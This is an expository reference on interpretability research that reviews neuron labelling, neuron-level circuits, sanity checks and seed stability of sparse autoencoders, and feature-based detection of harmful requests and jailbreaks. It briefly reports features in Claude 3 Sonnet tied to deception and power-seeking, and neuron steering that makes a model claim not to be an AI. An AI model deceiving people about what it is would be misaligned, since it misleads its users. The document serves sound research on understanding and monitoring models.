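*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another copy. Most neurons could still have one main function in each copy, but training can evidently divide functions among neurons in many ways, so a label for a particular neuron usually applies to only one copy of the model.

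### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

Cammarata's colleagues published the technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and so is not a small model. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

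They first tested whether weak activations matter. At every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. According to the paper, neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its values. This gives some support for ignoring weak activations when judging what a neuron does, at least in this model.

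Tigges and colleagues then gave "one job" a more specific meaning. They traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire and which later ones use its output, rather than looking for what the activating texts have in common. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. This partly answers Nanda's objection because the number of modes depends on the model's computation rather than on a reader's sense of what belongs together. However, the researchers still had to choose how similar two firings must be to share a mode. They also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

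Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways. A judge model could use a description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy contrast. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The third test resembles the ablation score from 2023. The researchers ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it measures the effect on the model's predictions.

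### Circuits made of neurons

A small model provides the clearest evidence that neurons can explain a response. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than features to reproduce how a model matches a verb to its subject. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and closed the gap with two changes.

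The first change was to use the hidden units of the MLP layers instead of the entries of their output, which Marks and colleagues had also called neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which creates a pressure during training to align meaningful patterns with individual units that is absent for the output entries. Circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output entries.

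Second, the researchers changed how they estimate a neuron's influence. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. The new study used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, taken from the original run. For example, given an input of 2, SiLU multiplies it by 0.88 and returns 1.76. RelP uses 0.88 as the slope, so it credits the input with 1.76, exactly the output. The true slope at that point is 1.09, which would credit the input with 2.18.

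When two numbers are multiplied, as in SiLU(g) × u, RelP halves the credit each receives. If they are 3 and 4, the output is 12. Without the halving, each would get credit for all 12, for a total of 24. RelP gives each 6 instead, so the credit at every layer adds up to the same total.

The researchers chose the neurons with the highest scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, the circuit reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when everything else was held at its average. Removing those neurons from the intact model eliminated almost all of the preference. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two, so the circuit may contain fewer distinct neurons, out of the nearly 460,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

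Circuits built from autoencoder features were about equally small, but they could also include reconstruction errors, whereas neuron circuits consist entirely of parts of the model. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

The researchers also traced how the model answers the question about the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. Earlier work had used transcoders to find the same kind of intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B. Working with neurons doesn't require a second network, which might compute the answer differently from the original model.

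A small circuit doesn't guarantee that its neurons are readable. One of the 200 neurons that determine the verb can also do other things in other sentences. The two findings support each other only if someone checks what each neuron in the circuit responds to.

### What one neuron does to a response

Neurons, like features, can directly affect particular tokens. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, an exploratory post, compared the direction each neuron writes to the residual stream with the model's vector for each token. A minority of neurons, mostly in the later layers, lined up closely with a token. The token that such a neuron promotes can serve as part of its label.

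The *Neuron Persona Library* shows more directly how single neurons change what a model writes. It took a chat model with 442,368 neurons, fewer than Pythia-6.9B has, and pushed each neuron up and then down while the model answered "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 4.0% were off topic.

So one neuron can be enough to change an answer, but usually isn't. As with feature steering, the result doesn't show what the neuron does at ordinary activation strengths.

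### How many neurons a model needs at once

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single large mixture-of-experts model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9%, the increase in Goodfire's experiment, and measured how many neurons the model had to keep at each token to stay within that limit.

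In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token is about 20 times as high. The share also fell with size, and the number rose, in the three other families of dense models, which have no experts and use every MLP layer in full for every token:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
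| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models are above the ten-billion-parameter limit for small models, but all the OLMo and Granite models in the table are below it, so the pattern doesn't depend on including large models.

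These numbers are far higher than the 200 neurons in the verb circuit because the model had to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, with every other neuron set to zero. The verb circuit only had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, with every other neuron held at its average.

The researchers also questioned whether Goodfire's 7.8% is as low as it looks, because that test left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The choice of ranking therefore makes a considerable difference. Ranking neurons by their effect on the output, rather than by the strength of their activation, might lower the shares for the small models too.

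Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to only a few distinct tokens among those the router had sent them. They seemed almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used. A small dense model has no router to sort tokens in advance.

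If the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons at each token, then its average neuron is needed at 37.9% of tokens. A neuron that mattered only in text about Colorado would be needed at a tiny fraction of them. Either many of this model's neurons are needed across a wide range of text, or a sizeable group is needed almost all the time. In both cases, a label based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly would leave out much of what it contributes. The case for ignoring weak activations is also less convincing here than in Goodfire's model, because a small model can't lose as many of them without harm.

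This agrees with what Cammarata saw when he trained InceptionV1 at different sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Similarly, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per property on average. The 2023 scores instead fell as models got larger, but they measured how well GPT-4 described neurons, and narrow or abstract neurons may have been harder for it to describe.

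Small models therefore take less work to read neuron by neuron but are probably harder to label well. The smallest Gemma 3 model has only about 37,000 neurons, few enough for AI agents to examine each one in detail. The result might be a list of broad functions with many exceptions, whereas the same work on a larger model would produce more specific labels. The figures of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B fit that expectation, but they don't test it properly because the models also differ in age and design. The neuron count from inneratom-ai doesn't test it either, because it measures how many neurons matter at once, not how many meanings each one has. The researchers say their next study will test the 90% claim by labelling neurons.

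## Checking the maps against chance, other seeds and simpler methods

Unlike neurons, dictionary features come from a separately trained autoencoder, so some might reflect the text, the autoencoder's design or its random starting values rather than anything the model learned. Several groups have tested for this by building dictionaries that should be worse than the real ones and checking whether they score lower. Others have trained the same dictionary many times from different random starting values, or compared dictionaries with simpler methods on a practical task.

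### Models with random weights

A dictionary for a model with random weights can't contain anything the model learned about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for several randomised copies of each. In one copy, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding. A third was Pythia before training. As a control, they ran the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared.

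The score for each dictionary was based on 100 of its features. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was similar for the trained model and the randomised copies, while the control was near chance. In many cases, the autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of the randomised copies about as well as those of the trained model. The gap between the trained model and its randomised copies was wider in the smallest models, and the randomised copies of Pythia-70M got relatively low scores.

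A random network can have readable features because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few features remain active, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity sometimes even made their input look sparser. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in Pythia.

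The features did differ in kind. To measure how many different tokens a feature responds to, the researchers used entropy:

H = −(sum over tokens t of pₜ log₂ pₜ)

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the randomised copies it stayed low, so many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract feature, though, because the control had high entropy throughout.

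These results make the average description score weaker evidence that a dictionary reflects learning. They don't show that the trained models' features are artefacts, since two dictionaries can get the same average with very different features. Heap and colleagues didn't test how individual features affect the output. In an earlier test of that kind, the features of Bricken and colleagues' scrambled model scored no better than chance. Experiments that change a trained model's behaviour in a specific way, such as making Gemma 2 decline questions about famous people, are therefore much harder to dismiss as chance.

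Another weakness of the average is that it counts every feature equally, however often each one fires. Suppose 9,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are readable but each fires on only 0.01% of tokens, while the other 1,000 are unreadable and each fires on 5%. Then 90% of the features are readable, but the average token activates 50 unreadable features and only 0.9 readable ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who described this problem in 2025, recommend also reporting a score that weights each feature by how often it fires.

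### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but randomised part of the dictionary, testing three versions. (The group includes the three researchers who wrote *Sparse Transformer*.) The first had a fixed random decoder, which sets the feature directions. The second had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines what activates each feature. In the third, the feature directions started at random and could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

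These results are for Gemma 2 2B, and the best possible score is 1. The first row is for JumpReLU dictionaries. The others are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. The number of active features varies between rows.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
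| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The version that stayed near its random start did about as well as the trained dictionary on two of the three tests for which it has a score here, and not much worse on reconstruction. But the limit on how far its directions could move from their start still left it plenty of room to learn. Two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, while a direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can turn until its similarity with that feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit. The two versions with a fixed random part were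 clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts.

Fixed random directions did as well as learned ones at detecting concepts, which makes sense because that test doesn't use the directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows this more simply by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature fires on the same text as before but writes a different feature's direction. Scores on three of six standard tests, two for detecting concepts and one for descriptions, stayed within the normal variation between runs. Scores fell sharply on the other three, which change the features and measure the result.

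A completely random dictionary did much worse than the real one on all six tests. It still scored about 0.74 on the two detection tests, so a careless reader could mistake it for a weak but working dictionary. The likely reason, according to Korznikov and colleagues, is that almost any concept will match a few of the tens of thousands of features by chance.

They also tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions. They made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

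When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered three. The features were therefore recoverable, but BatchTopK's failure didn't show in its reconstruction, which was moderately good. Packing so many features into 100 dimensions probably causes more interference than a real model has, so these percentages don't apply to Gemma.

### Different seeds, different features

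If a dictionary found the model's own features, training it again from a different random starting point should produce the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both dictionaries were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

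The researchers paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. These unmatched features had lower description scores on average, but some were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the dictionary it was compared with had a similarity of 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses readable features that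 another training run would have found.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger or had more active features per token, and more when they were trained for longer. Dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty agreed more often than TopK ones, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported results that were robust to the seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which may partly explain similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

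The features that recur seem to matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. Many appeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The 75% isn't comparable with the 42% for Pythia because these dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder had to match.

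Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to compensate for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. About 39% of these descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% of those for stable features.

Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of dividing up the same space. Take the three directions 120 degrees apart from the first worked example in this reference. A second autoencoder could learn three directions halfway between them:

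| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First seed | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| Second seed | 60° | 180° | 300° |

Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with positive activations. But the closest directions between the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable directions were concentrated in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones occupied, and roughly the same region appeared with every seed. That region still covered about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding it with every seed is much weaker agreement than finding the same features.

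Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several seeds and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Choosing recurring features makes a map more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. A feature can also recur because of a pattern in the text or a tendency of the autoencoder.

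The seed results are compatible with other research that has found matching features in different models. Anthropic's Arabic feature had a close match in a second one-layer model, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identified corresponding features across different architectures. If two dictionaries of 131,000 features share only 30%, they still have more than 39,000 features in common, enough to supply many convincing examples.

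The comparisons also use different standards. Directions in two separately trained models can't be compared directly, so Bricken and colleagues matched features that activate on the same text. Features that often activate together can still point in quite different directions within their own models. Two models may therefore represent many of the same things even though no dictionary gives the single correct list of features for either.

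### Detecting harmful requests

An imperfect map could still be useful. Smith and colleagues tested whether features could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B better than a linear probe that uses the whole activation. They trained both detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on new data from other collections. This data used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

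The probe did better than the features on both familiar and new data, with AUCs of 1.0 and 0.999. The researchers had expected the features to do better on new data, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. But the best single feature couldn't fit even the training examples well, and detectors with about 20 features worked nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

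Part of the problem was that the dictionaries missed some information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on new data. A reconstruction can therefore seem adequate when it is tested only on familiar data.

The features were more useful for finding a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. These corrections probably helped the linear probe too.

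Sam Marks, who led the work on grammar circuits in Pythia, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors, because the test depends on whether a rule based on a few concepts works better on new data. He considers it fairer to have a person decide which features a classifier should ignore, as in his team's experiment with biographies. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests the dictionaries failed to find the right concepts.

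The result doesn't rule out that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts in Gemma, in which case a good dictionary would not have one feature for it. However, other tests have given similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that feature-based probes don't consistently beat simpler ones, even under difficult conditions. In AxBench, steering with simple averages worked better than steering with features, though Jørgensen and Hansen have partly rebutted that result. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploring models and data. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

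### Better reconstruction, but not always better features

Researchers have usually judged a new kind of autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations with a given number of active features. But a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild them perfectly and explain nothing, by having a separate entry for every possible activation and using one entry at a time.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. Its eight measures covered reconstructing activations, describing features, detecting concepts and changing one concept without affecting others. Dictionaries with better reconstruction didn't reliably do better on the other measures.

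The clearest case was the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, so general features can't leave out cases that more specific features would cover. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK ones, but at the usual sparsity levels they had less absorption (where a feature such as "starts with S" fails to fire on "short") and separated concepts best on several measures.

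Larger dictionaries also had mixed results. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and description scores. But it clearly worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka, and it made most designs worse at removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting is the cause. They also found no single best level of sparsity. Having fewer active features often made them easier to describe, but having more improved reconstruction and reduced absorption.

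### Model size and the map of Claude 3 Sonnet

The effect of model size is hard to isolate in these studies because larger models usually get larger dictionaries. Heap and colleagues gave every model 64 features per dimension of its residual stream, so the narrowing gap between trained and random models could come from the size of the dictionary, the model or both. The low overlap between seeds in Llama 3 8B could have the same causes. The neuron counts from inneratom-ai avoid this problem because they don't use a dictionary.

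Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries of the same sizes for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In a test of removing an unwanted concept from a classifier, the Matryoshka design outperformed other designs in Gemma but not in Pythia. They suggest the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well. If so, a low score can result from a weak model as well as from a poor dictionary.

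Eight months after Anthropic's one-layer study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested the method on a much larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle of the model, whereas the one-layer study had used MLP neurons.

The dictionaries again contained features with specific meanings, and researchers could again change the model's responses by fixing a feature at a chosen value. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* became widely known for the "Golden Gate Claude" experiment, which used that feature to steer the model.

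Other features in Claude had no counterpart among those reported for the one-layer model. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, while the small model processed only text and had separate features for particular scripts. Others responded to errors in code or to sycophantic praise. The comparison can't show that size alone produced these features, because Claude also has many more layers and different training data, and its features were extracted with far larger dictionaries.

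Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against reading too much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent lies without telling them. A deception feature might activate when Claude reads a crime novel, for example.

The map was also far from complete. According to *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a set of reading notes, fewer than 300 features were active on each token on average, and larger dictionaries had a larger share of features that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary of 34 million entries therefore describes fewer than 34 million working features. It also covers only one point in the network, so it can't show how earlier layers produce a feature or how later layers use it.
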